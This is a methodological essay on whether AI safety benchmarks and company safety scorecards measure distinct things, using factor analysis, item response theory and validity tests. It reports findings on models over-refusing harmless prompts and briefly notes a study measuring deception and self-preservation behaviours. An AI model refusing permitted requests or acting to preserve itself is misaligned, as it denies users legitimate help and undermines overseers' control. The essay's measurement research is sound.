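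A saturated benchmark can still identify a model that is much worse than its rivals, and it may distinguish between models weaker than those tested. But it can't support a ranking of the top models, and its correlations with other benchmarks are likely to be mostly noise.

### Correlations, eigenvalues and factors

Suppose a researcher has four benchmarks, two for refusal and two for truthfulness. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair and arranges the results in a grid called the correlation matrix. This grid is small enough to read by eye, but for forty benchmarks, or 400 prompts, researchers summarise the grid with eigenvalues.

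The first eigenvalue is the largest variance across models that any weighted sum of the benchmark scores can have, with each benchmark's scores in standard units and the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Without that limit, larger weights would always give a larger variance. The next eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so with four benchmarks, a first eigenvalue of 3.4 means that a single weighted sum accounts for 85 per cent of the variance in the models' standardized scores.

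| Correlations among the four benchmarks | Eigenvalues | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every pair | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | one score |
| 0.8 within refusal and within truthfulness, 0 between them | 1.8, 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 | two separate scores |
| 0.8 within each, 0.4 between them | 2.6, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 | two related scores, perhaps with a general one above them |
| 0 for every pair | 1, 1, 1, 1 | no shared score |

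When few models have been tested, unrelated benchmarks correlate by chance, which pushes the first eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this by generating many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and counting a real eigenvalue only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues in the same position. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour and got a cut-off of 5.34, far above 1.

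Factor analysis estimates the factors themselves. In the reflective equation, one hidden attribute plus error produces each score. Factor analysis extends this to several hidden attributes and gives every benchmark a loading on each. Many sets of loadings fit the same correlations equally well, so researchers "rotate" the solution towards one in which each benchmark loads strongly on as few factors as possible. They compare solutions with different numbers of factors by how closely each reproduces the correlations. Researchers choose the factors' names themselves, after seeing which benchmarks group together.

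### Item response theory

Prompts differ in difficulty, and this complicates any analysis of single prompts. Perhaps most models refuse to write a threatening letter, while few refuse a subtle request for help with fraud. The two prompts will then produce different patterns of passes and failures even if both depend on the same tendency to refuse. Item response theory, which testers of people have long used, allows for this. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that model m passes item j:

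P(xₘⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

- xₘⱼ is 1 if the model passes the item and 0 if it fails, and e is the constant 2.718.
- θₘ (theta) is the model's level on the hidden attribute. The literature calls it "ability", even when the attribute is a tendency to refuse.
- bⱼ is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing.
- aⱼ is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.

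If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 passes with probability 0.88 and a model with an ability of −1 passes with probability 0.12. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so a pass is much weaker evidence of which model produced it.

In the multidimensional version, each model has several abilities and each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. To decide how many abilities a benchmark needs, researchers hide some of the responses, fit versions with different numbers of abilities to the rest, and compare how well each version predicts the hidden responses. A single score is enough if the version with one ability predicts them as well as the versions with several.

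A weaker test is whether the one-ability version reproduces the order of the models. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted it to six safety benchmarks and obtained rank correlations of at least 0.97 with the ordinary scores. This suggests the fitting worked, but it is poor evidence that each benchmark measures one thing, because an estimate based on a model's passes and failures could hardly produce a very different order. They also say that safety may not be a single trait.

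The ability estimates also put wide gaps between the models that scored highest on Anthropic's red-teaming prompts. Models with pass rates of 0.957 and 0.999 ended up nearly five units of ability apart. On 1,000 prompts, that is the difference between 43 failures and one. The exact position of the best models therefore depends on a few responses and on whether the judge scored them correctly.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

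*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the largest study of this kind so far. The researchers collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with the two-parameter formula and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score on every retained item.

One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. The one-factor solution reproduced the correlations badly, with an error index of 0.32 where 0.06 or less counts as close. On another index, which should reach 0.95, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97. The researchers settled on three factors and named them:

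| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmark scores responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | a language model as judge, for all four |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | text similarity; an automatic classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | a search for set phrases, for both |

The clearest finding is a trade-off within the refusal factor, where models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts only look harmful.

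As with the refusal composite, averaging all eight benchmarks cancels part of the signal. Their average correlation was 0.10 when each was scored in its original direction. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation among the three refusal benchmarks from below zero to 0.78. The reversed composite measures strictness well, but a model could get a top score by refusing everything, so a top score does not indicate ideal safety.

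The evidence for two factors is stronger than the evidence for three. A common variant of parallel analysis kept only two. When the researchers fitted a multidimensional model directly to all the items, without using the benchmark abilities, adding a second ability improved the predictions a great deal, and adding a third improved them by less than half as much. The two-ability model also did best on a criterion that penalises complexity. The researchers treat "at least two" as the secure conclusion.

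The grouping may also partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored, as listed in the last column of the table. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as judge, while both in the contextual harm factor are scored by checking for set phrases. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer test refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, yet neither is in HarmBench's factor. Scoring method is less likely to explain the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, since a shared method would normally make scores rise together. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would help to show how much the method matters. The researchers warn that their factor names summarise a pattern of loadings and are not validated constructs.

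### The HarmBench audit

Even a single benchmark can contain several factors. Stewart and colleagues examined HarmBench using the responses that HELM Safety publishes for 81 models. They counted a response as a pass only if both of the language models that judged it gave it full marks on a five-point scale. The 398 usable items were of three types: 199 direct requests ("standard"), 99 requests inside a longer scenario ("contextual") and 100 requests to reproduce protected text ("copyright").

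They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. They measured error with log-loss, which is lower when a statistical model gave a higher probability to what happened. Guessing 50 per cent every time would score 0.693.

| Statistical model | Dimensions | Loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter formula | 1 | 0.470 |
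| The same, plus a minimum chance of passing for each item | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter formula, with items free to load on every dimension | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| One dimension for each of the three types of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| One dimension for each of HarmBench's seven subjects | 7 | 0.255 |

The fair comparison is between losses of 0.322 and 0.258. The loss of 0.470 exaggerates the weakness of a single dimension, because a simpler one-dimensional version, which gives every item the same discrimination, reached 0.330. The two-parameter formula includes that version as a special case, so its worse result points to a problem with the estimation. A loss of 0.322 means the actual outcome was typically given a probability of about 72 per cent, and a loss of 0.258 means about 77 per cent. The gain is modest but consistent, since three dimensions did better in all five splits.

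The number of dimensions is less certain. Seven dimensions predicted only slightly better than three. Stewart and colleagues prefer three because it needs fewer estimates, but they claim only that one is too few.

The estimated factors for standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright factor correlated less strongly with them, at 0.451 and 0.603. This makes sense because whether a model reproduces a song or a page of a novel depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, so a model that never learned the text can pass without refusing.

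Without its copyright items, HarmBench arguably measures refusal well enough for practical purposes. When Stewart and colleagues removed those items, separate dimensions for standard and contextual requests still predicted better than a single dimension in every split, but the loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. They read this as a sign of some remaining structure, which does not by itself establish two distinct attributes. Most of the case against a single HarmBench score therefore rests on the copyright items, which make up a quarter of the benchmark and which a publisher could report separately.

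### Differential item functioning

If a benchmark measures one attribute, two models with the same level of that attribute should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. A gap in average scores is not enough to show this, because one developer's models may refuse more often. The comparison has to allow for that difference first.

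Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 within each band. Suppose that in one band six OpenAI models pass an item and two fail, while three Anthropic models pass and three fail. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 3. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one ratio for each item. A ratio far from 1 suggests that the item may be easier for one company's models than for the other's models of similar refusal ability.

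Among 398 items, some ratios will be extreme by chance. To allow for this, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the most extreme ratio in each set. They flagged an item only if its actual ratio was more extreme than 95 per cent of these simulated extremes.

The method flagged 13 items when Stewart and colleagues matched models on a single HarmBench score, but only one when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability. A second method, which does not divide ability into bands, flagged 17 items with the single score and two with the separate abilities. Mixing different abilities in one score can produce this pattern. If one developer's models are better at withholding protected text and another's are better at refusing direct requests, models with equal totals will differ on both types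 of item, so the developer will appear to matter.

The fall in flags is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. The separate ability estimates come from the same items being tested, so they can hide a real difference between developers. With 11 models in one group, small differences would also be hard to detect. The method also doesn't detect gaps that run through the whole test. Closed models passed 77.6 per cent of items on average and open-weight models passed 50.7 per cent, but the method flagged no items because the matching removed this gap.

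The same approach works with other groupings. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts across ten languages and looked for those that were unexpectedly hard in one of them. Some of the most extreme cases were severe mistranslations, although translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation overall. Finding specific items to reread may be the most practical use of the method for a rubric's publisher.

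### Benchmarks with the same label

Rubrics often rely on labels, so a "bias" dimension takes its score from whichever bias benchmark is available. Desai and colleagues tested how reliable this is. They labelled each of their 56 benchmarks "reasoning", "refusal", "bias" or similar, according to what its designers said it measures. They kept 48 after dropping four that were saturated and four whose scores depended on whether a model followed the answer format.

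Two benchmarks with the same label should rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. The average correlation between same-label benchmarks was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Many of the correlations for refusal, bias and unsafe text detection were near zero or negative.

An analysis of single items gave a similar result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared predictions of hidden responses that used a separate ability for each benchmark with predictions that used one shared ability. They measured accuracy as the chance that a prediction ranks a random pass above a random failure. Among benchmarks with the same label, separate abilities raised that chance by 0.012 for capability pairs and 0.032 for safety pairs. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark.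 Rankings on these pairs had an average correlation of −0.42, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a similar opposition.

Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed with one another as closely as those with the same label, so agreement within a label is weak evidence that it names a separate ability. "Reasoning" and "knowledge" may be two names for one general ability. Scores on some of the safety benchmarks also rise with that ability.

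Safety benchmarks disagree partly because their designers score answers differently. Sharing a score format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label did. When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks only by whether a language model judged the answers, sharing a label no longer helped predict the correlation. A multiple-choice test of refusal resembled other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled other tests of refusal. Similarly, one bias benchmark's scores for gender and race agreed with each other far more closely than two bias benchmarks' scores for gender did.

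Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have many aspects. They also assigned the labels themselves by grouping vague descriptions, so some pairs of benchmarks may never have been meant to measure the same thing. In either case, replacing one bias benchmark with another in a rubric probably changes what the rubric measures, even though the dimension keeps its name.

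### Studies that found a single factor

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested refusal on MultiJail, a set of prompts covering 18 kinds of harm, and found that the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. They treat a test as one-dimensional when this ratio is above 3, so the result means that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

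*Pressure Reveals Character* covers a wider range of conduct, including deception, privacy and self-preservation. Its first factor had an eigenvalue of 22.28, or 60.2 per cent of the total for 37 behaviours, and no other factor exceeded the cut-off for chance. Thirty-six of the 37 behaviours loaded positively on this first factor. Self-preservation was an exception to the general pattern, correlating negatively with several other behaviours. With only 24 models, however, the cut-off was so high that the analysis could easily have missed a real but smaller second factor.

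These findings conflict less with the HarmBench audit than they first appear to. In the seven-subject version of the audit, scores on the subjects other than copyright often correlated at between 0.65 and 0.85. This is roughly what we would expect if models have a general readiness to refuse that varies somewhat by subject. The extra factors appear when the test includes something other than plain refusal, such as copyrighted text, harmless requests or questions of fact. The evidence therefore gives some support for reporting refusal across many kinds of harm as a single score, but very little for averaging refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness and calling the result one attribute.

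Random variation in the answers also affects the count, because a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. When Zhang and colleagues simulated responses that depended on only one factor, the first component captured just 24 per cent of the variance with one response per prompt, and 73 per cent with ten. A low percentage for the first component therefore doesn't prove that several attributes exist. Methods such as parallel analysis and predicting hidden responses are better guides.

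### Few models, many of them related

Studies of human tests usually have thousands of test-takers. The factor analyses in these studies used between 24 and 134 models, and sometimes many more items than models, which makes the estimates fragile. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split its models into halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked them in the other. These items kept only 28 per cent of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised the figures to 68 and 76 per cent.

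In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study the same weakness. They compared four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions, using realistic values from six benchmarks. The classical methods can become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the set of models is small or when abilities do not follow a bell curve. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, one of the four methods, on 81 models. Their main argument relies on predicting hidden responses, so it is less vulnerable to this problem than the flags on individual items.

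The models are also related. Thirty-six of the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* come from Alibaba, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. The 61 configurations in the study by Zhang and colleagues come from only 16 models, most of them tested at several randomness settings. These samples therefore provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. Desai and colleagues accounted for this in their margins of error by resampling whole model families instead of individual models.

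Results also depend on which models are tested. Spagliardi and colleagues stress that an item's difficulty and discrimination are relative to the models in the pool. Desai and colleagues split their models at October 2024 and repeated the analysis. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among the older models and 0.38 among the newer ones, so the problem is not limited to weak early models. The correlation between refusal and over-refusal weakened, from −0.51 among the older models to −0.30 among the newer ones. Developers may be getting better at training models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, the strictness factor could fade, and a rubric built around it would need to be tested again.

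Researchers can work around the shortage of independent models by deliberately creating variants of the same model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used prompts and further training to push three base models towards various traits, producing between 73 and 89 variants of each. A separate factor analysis for each base model found three behavioural factors every time. The similarity between matching factors was at least 0.92, on a scale where random data rarely exceeded 0.58. This is better evidence of a stable structure than one analysis of a mixed pool, but traits that move together when someone alters a model may not vary together among the models that companies sell.

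### If safety is a formative index

Low correlations don't count against a formative index. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that need not correlate. A publisher could treat model safety in the same way, with refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth as separate requirements. The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is then a reason to include both, because otherwise a developer could raise the score by making the model refuse more of everything. Saturation also matters less, because a benchmark that every model passes still shows that they all meet one of the requirements, even though it can't rank them.

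This is a good defence of a broad safety index, but not of reading HarmBench as a measure of refusal. Statistics are still needed to check such an index for overlap. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models so similarly that an index containing both counts nearly the same behaviour twice. That is fine if the publisher wants refusal to count double, but the publisher should decide this deliberately rather than let the available benchmarks determine it. Within HarmBench, the number of items in each category also sets that category's weight. Copyright requests make up 100 of the 398 items in the audit, and chemical and biological harm makes up 56. Anyone who defends the HarmBench score as an index of harmful output has to explain why copying protected text should count for nearly twice as much as help with chemical or biological weapons.

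## Testing whether company grades measure separate things

Researchers can check company grades the same way as benchmark scores, but with far less data, because a scorecard covers only a dozen or so companies. The Future of Life Institute says the six domains of its AI Safety Index capture different aspects of responsible development. If so, we might expect companies to be strong in some domains and weak in others.

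### The grades and their correlations

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave these grades, in which a plus or minus is worth 0.3 points:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.3) | B− (2.7) | B− (2.7) | D+ (1.3) | B (3.0) | B+ (3.3) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) | C (2.0) | B− (2.7) |
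| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | D (1.0) | C− (1.7) | B− (2.7) |
| Meta | D+ (1.3) | D− (0.7) | C− (1.7) | F (0) | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Z.ai | F (0) | C− (1.7) | D− (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (0) | C− (1.7) | D− (0.7) | F (0) | D− (0.7) | D (1.0) |
| xAI | D− (0.7) | F (0) | D (1.0) | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | D− (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D− (0.7) |
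| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D− (0.7) |

To correlate two domains, take each company's distance from the average in both, multiply the two distances and add up the products. Then divide by the largest total that columns with that much spread could produce. For Risk Assessment and Current Harms the total is 4.95 and the maximum is 8.25, so the correlation is 0.60. The full set is:

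| | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Current Harms | | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Safety Frameworks | | | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Existential Safety | | | | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Governance | | | | | 0.95 |

The average correlation between pairs of grades is 0.85. The first eigenvalue is 5.29 out of a possible 6, so one weighted sum accounts for 88 per cent of the variance in the standardized grades. Someone who knows only a company's Information Sharing grade can make a good guess at most of the others.

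Current Harms is the exception, with an average correlation of 0.72 with the other five domains, which correlate with one another at 0.92. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud account for much of the difference, since both have a C− for Current Harms and nothing above a D elsewhere. Current Harms is also the domain that relies most on tests that outsiders can run on the models.

Correlations do not reflect the average grade in each domain, so the domains can still be informative about the industry as a whole. The average is 1.6 points for Information Sharing and 0.4 for Existential Safety.

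### What nine companies can support

The three leaders are far ahead of the rest, and a gap like that can produce high correlations by itself. Without them, every company has an F for Existential Safety, so that domain can't be correlated with the others. The average correlation for the remaining ten pairs of domains falls from 0.85 to 0.52, and most of the fall involves Current Harms. Its average correlation with the other four domains drops from 0.71 to 0.08, while those four still correlate with one another at 0.81. Among the weaker companies, the index has something like two dimensions, one for Current Harms and one for the other four domains.

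The margins of error are wide. The standard formula, which treats the nine companies as a random sample, gives a 95 per cent interval of −0.11 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.60, and 0.87 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.97.

Rounding also loses information. The institute rounds average grades down to a letter, so OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 becomes a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. Most letters cover a band of 0.3 or 0.4 points, but an F covers everything below 0.7, and 18 of the 54 grades are Fs. Some of those Fs are scores above zero. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 implies about 2 points in total across the six domains, and its D− accounts for less than half of that, so the rest must come from domains graded F.

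Replacing each letter with the middle of its band changes the 0.60 correlation to 0.64 and the 0.97 correlation to 0.96, so the choice of points matters little. But using midpoints can't recover the differences hidden among the six Fs for Existential Safety. The 0.97 correlation mostly shows that the same three companies lead in both domains.

The pattern can also change between editions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Risk Assessment and Current Harms correlated at 0.94 across seven companies, compared with 0.64 for the same seven in 2026. The two new indicators in Current Harms may explain part of the drop, but the models and the evidence had also changed.

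### Diligence, halo or disclosure

One explanation for the correlations is that some companies really are more diligent than others about everything. In that case a single grade describes each company fairly well.

Another is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every separate rating. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 thought a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality was unreasonably high. The halo effect could also affect the index, because reviewers know which company they are grading and use their own weights to give one grade for a whole domain.

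The reviewers' comments contain a few hints. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, but both received a D− for Safety Frameworks, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek, which also has no framework and signed the same Chinese industry commitments, received an F. Reviewers also found Alibaba Cloud "stronger than expected" on benchmarks, so they evidently started with a lower expectation, although in this case they revised it based on the evidence.

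Averaging the grades should weaken any halo effect specific to one reviewer, because unrelated impressions partly cancel out. It does not reduce an impression the whole panel shares, such as one based on a company's reputation among safety researchers.

The grades may also move together because all of them depend on how much a company discloses. The institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. In Governance, the weaker companies' grades were based largely on a lack of evidence, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret it. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

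If disclosure drives the grades, Information Sharing should correlate most strongly with the other domains, and Current Harms most weakly, because benchmark results depend less on what a company publishes. The grades fit both predictions, with Information Sharing's correlations averaging 0.92. But the other explanations predict much the same pattern, because diligent companies are likely to publish more, and a reviewer's general impression of a company has less influence when the reviewer has test results.

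Individual cases are also hard to interpret. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, but reviewers were also responding to reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

### The multitrait-multimethod design

Campbell and Fiske designed a method for separating such explanations. They argued that every score combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so a correlation between two scores can come from either. To tell them apart, a researcher measures several traits by each of several methods and correlates everything with everything. They set four requirements:

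1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar whichever methods are used.

In their invented example, two methods of measuring trait A correlate at 0.57. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both, but at only 0.22 when different methods measure them. The difference indicates how much the shared method adds to the correlation.

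Real data often looked worse. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Correlations between peer ratings of different traits ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, while correlations between peer ratings and test scores for the same trait ranged from 0.10 to 0.16. The test therefore gave almost no support for concluding from the peer ratings that the children differed in general good character.

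The published AI Safety Index is in the position of the peer ratings, with several traits and one method. One way to add methods is to treat each reviewer as a separate method, as Campbell and Fiske suggested for an earlier study of halo effects. This requires the individual grades, which the institute keeps confidential. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Same domain, different reviewers | Different domains, same reviewer | Different domains, different reviewers |
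|---|---|---|---|
| The domains are separate | high | low | low |
| Each reviewer has a private halo | low | high | low |
| Companies differ in general diligence | high | high | high |
| Grades depend on disclosure or shared reputation | high | high | high |

The last two rows are identical because all the reviewers read the same documents. Separating diligence from disclosure requires a method that uses different evidence. Auditors with access to internal records could score the same six domains, or employees could answer an anonymous survey. If companies differ in diligence, the auditors' scores should agree with the panel's grades. If disclosure is responsible, the panel's grades should agree with one another but not with the auditors' scores. Using a separate team of auditors for each domain would prevent one team's impression of a company from affecting the scores in all six.

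There would still be too few companies. Telling a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.9 takes about two dozen companies by the usual formula, and SaferAI found only twelve with a published safety framework. Marsh et al. have extended the design to use latent correlations, which estimate how the underlying traits relate once random error is removed, but better statistics can't make up for having so few companies.

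### Whether different scorecards agree

A second scorecard can serve as a rough second method. SaferAI's ratings overlap with the index's Safety Frameworks domain, and five companies appear in both:

| Company | Index: Safety Frameworks | SaferAI: overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− (2.7) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | 20% |
| Meta | C− (1.7) | 21% |
| xAI | D (1.0) | 16% |

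The correlation is 0.90, but with only five companies the interval around it runs from 0.07 to 0.99. The two scorecards are also not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied, and its own panel did only the grading. The links were closer in the 2025 edition. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) printed percentage scores on criteria in SaferAI's scheme, including 28 per cent for Anthropic and 5 per cent for xAI, and its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) did the same for another dimension.

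The raters also read different documents. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, whereas the index's reviewers read an April 2026 version, after the company had weakened its commitment to pause. Similar rankings from different documents could mean that the companies' relative positions are stable, or that raters respond to something other than the text.

SaferAI's four dimensions correlate less closely with one another than the index's six broad domains do. The opposite might be expected, because SaferAI's dimensions all describe one kind of document. Among the five companies that both scorecards cover, the average correlation is 0.50 for SaferAI and 0.94 for the index. Across all twelve of SaferAI's companies, its average is 0.60.

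One possible reason is that SaferAI's raters worked through 65 criteria with a checklist for each, so a general impression of the company had less influence than it would on a single letter grade for a whole domain. But the index also averages several reviewers' grades, which reduces random error and raises correlations even if general impressions had no effect.

SaferAI divided the scoring between researchers, which allows one more check for a halo effect. One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another gave those for governance. Pairs of dimensions with the same initial scorer correlate at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.53 for pairs with different initial scorers. A halo effect would produce a gap in this direction, but governance may correlate less with the other dimensions because it is a different subject. Two more researchers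 reviewed all the scores, which would make any halo effect harder to detect.

AI Lab Watch (2025) is a more independent comparison, though the index borrows AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. In July 2025 both rated Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and their overall scores correlate at 0.93. But AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI and Meta above xAI, while the index ranked both pairs in the opposite order.

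Both scorecards have a category for risk assessment, so part of Campbell and Fiske's test is possible. The two sets of risk assessment scores correlate at 0.93. That should be higher than the correlations between categories with different subjects, but it isn't:

| Index category, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch category, July 2025 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Risk assessment | 0.93 |
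| Current Harms | Risk assessment | 0.94 |
| Risk Assessment | Boosting safety research | 0.93 |

With six companies, these figures are effectively tied. The same three companies lead on both scorecards, which is some evidence for a broad ranking into tiers. There is no sign that either scorecard can measure risk assessment separately from a company's general standing.

### How disagreement between scorecards divides

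Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records show what more data makes possible. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies on 924 firms. Correlations between the agencies' overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99, but they measure something clearly defined, the probability of default, whereas ESG has no agreed definition.

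Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope is the effect of covering different subjects, measurement is the effect of giving the same subject different scores, and weight is the effect of counting subjects differently. Suppose two AI scorecards rate one company, with zero as the industry average:

| Subject | Scorecard A: score and weight | Scorecard B: score and weight |
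|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1.0 at 50% | 0 at 50% |
| Security | 0.5 at 30% | 0.5 at 50% |
| Whistleblowing | 1.0 at 20% | not covered |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The gap is 0.60. Whistleblowing, which only A covers, contributes 0.20 through scope. Giving both scorecards the same weights for the shared subjects, here 50 per cent for testing and 40 per cent for security, isolates the effect of measurement. With those weights, the different testing scores contribute 0.50. The remaining −0.10 is the effect of the scorecards' different weights, which slightly narrow the gap here.

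Berg and colleagues did this for real ratings by sorting 709 indicators into 64 categories and using regression to estimate the weight each agency gave to each category. Across all pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent. Under an alternative method, scope contributed as much as measurement, but weight still contributed little. Agreeing on weights would therefore have reduced the disagreement only slightly.

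The sources of disagreement between two ratings depended on how closely the ratings were related. KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably use similar data. Measurement accounted for only 17 per cent of their disagreement and scope for 81 per cent. The index and SaferAI share indicators and evidence, so they may resemble that pair more than they resemble two independent agencies.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A firm's identity explained 22 per cent of the variation in category scores. Allowing each agency its own general view of each firm raised this to 38 per cent. The increase was nearly the same, 15 points, after they allowed for firms being better in some categories than in others. They had several raters, many firms and scores for each category, so they could detect an effect that can't be detected from the published AI grades.

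They did not establish its cause. One possibility is that agencies assign analysts to firms instead of subjects, so one person's opinion of a firm affects all its scores. Another, which came up in their discussions with the agency S&P Global, is that some raters make it impossible for a firm to score well on an indicator if it leaves the matching survey question blank, whatever it does in practice. The AI Safety Index similarly gives zero for missing information about whistleblowing policies. The apparent halo may therefore be partly due to how raters score missing information.

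Fully breaking down the disagreements between AI company scorecards would require every scorecard's indicator scores and far more companies than exist at the frontier. SaferAI publishes its criterion scores, but the index's panel gives only domain grades. A reader can still examine a particular disagreement by hand, checking first whether the scorecards cover the same subjects and then whether they score the shared subjects differently.

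Ratings that disagree can still be useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings contain a signal, especially about stock returns. They oppose standardizing the ratings because that would entrench an imperfect measure that firms could learn to manipulate. AI scorecards that borrow one another's indicators run a similar risk, since borrowing makes them agree more without adding independent evidence.

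## Testing the weights and the combining rule

A publisher that has scored every dimension still has to decide how much each one counts and how to combine them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats weights as value judgements however they are set. The OECD thinks totals can still be useful if the publisher states its aims, explains its choices and tests how different choices would change the results. Readers can do much of that testing themselves if the scores are published.

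### Where the weights come from

Most indices give every dimension the same weight. The OECD points out that this is still a choice and can disguise a lack of evidence for anything better. The effect of equal weights also depends on how the publisher groups the indicators. In the AI Safety Index, the four Existential Safety indicators together carry a sixth of the total weight, as do the ten Information Sharing indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each Existential Safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as each Information Sharing indicator. Averaging all 37 indicators directly would instead give Information Sharing 27 per cent of the total weight and Existential Safety 11 per cent.

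A publisher can instead ask experts to divide, say, 100 points among the dimensions. This makes their priorities explicit, but the OECD recommends it for no more than 10 to 12 items because the task becomes too demanding with more.

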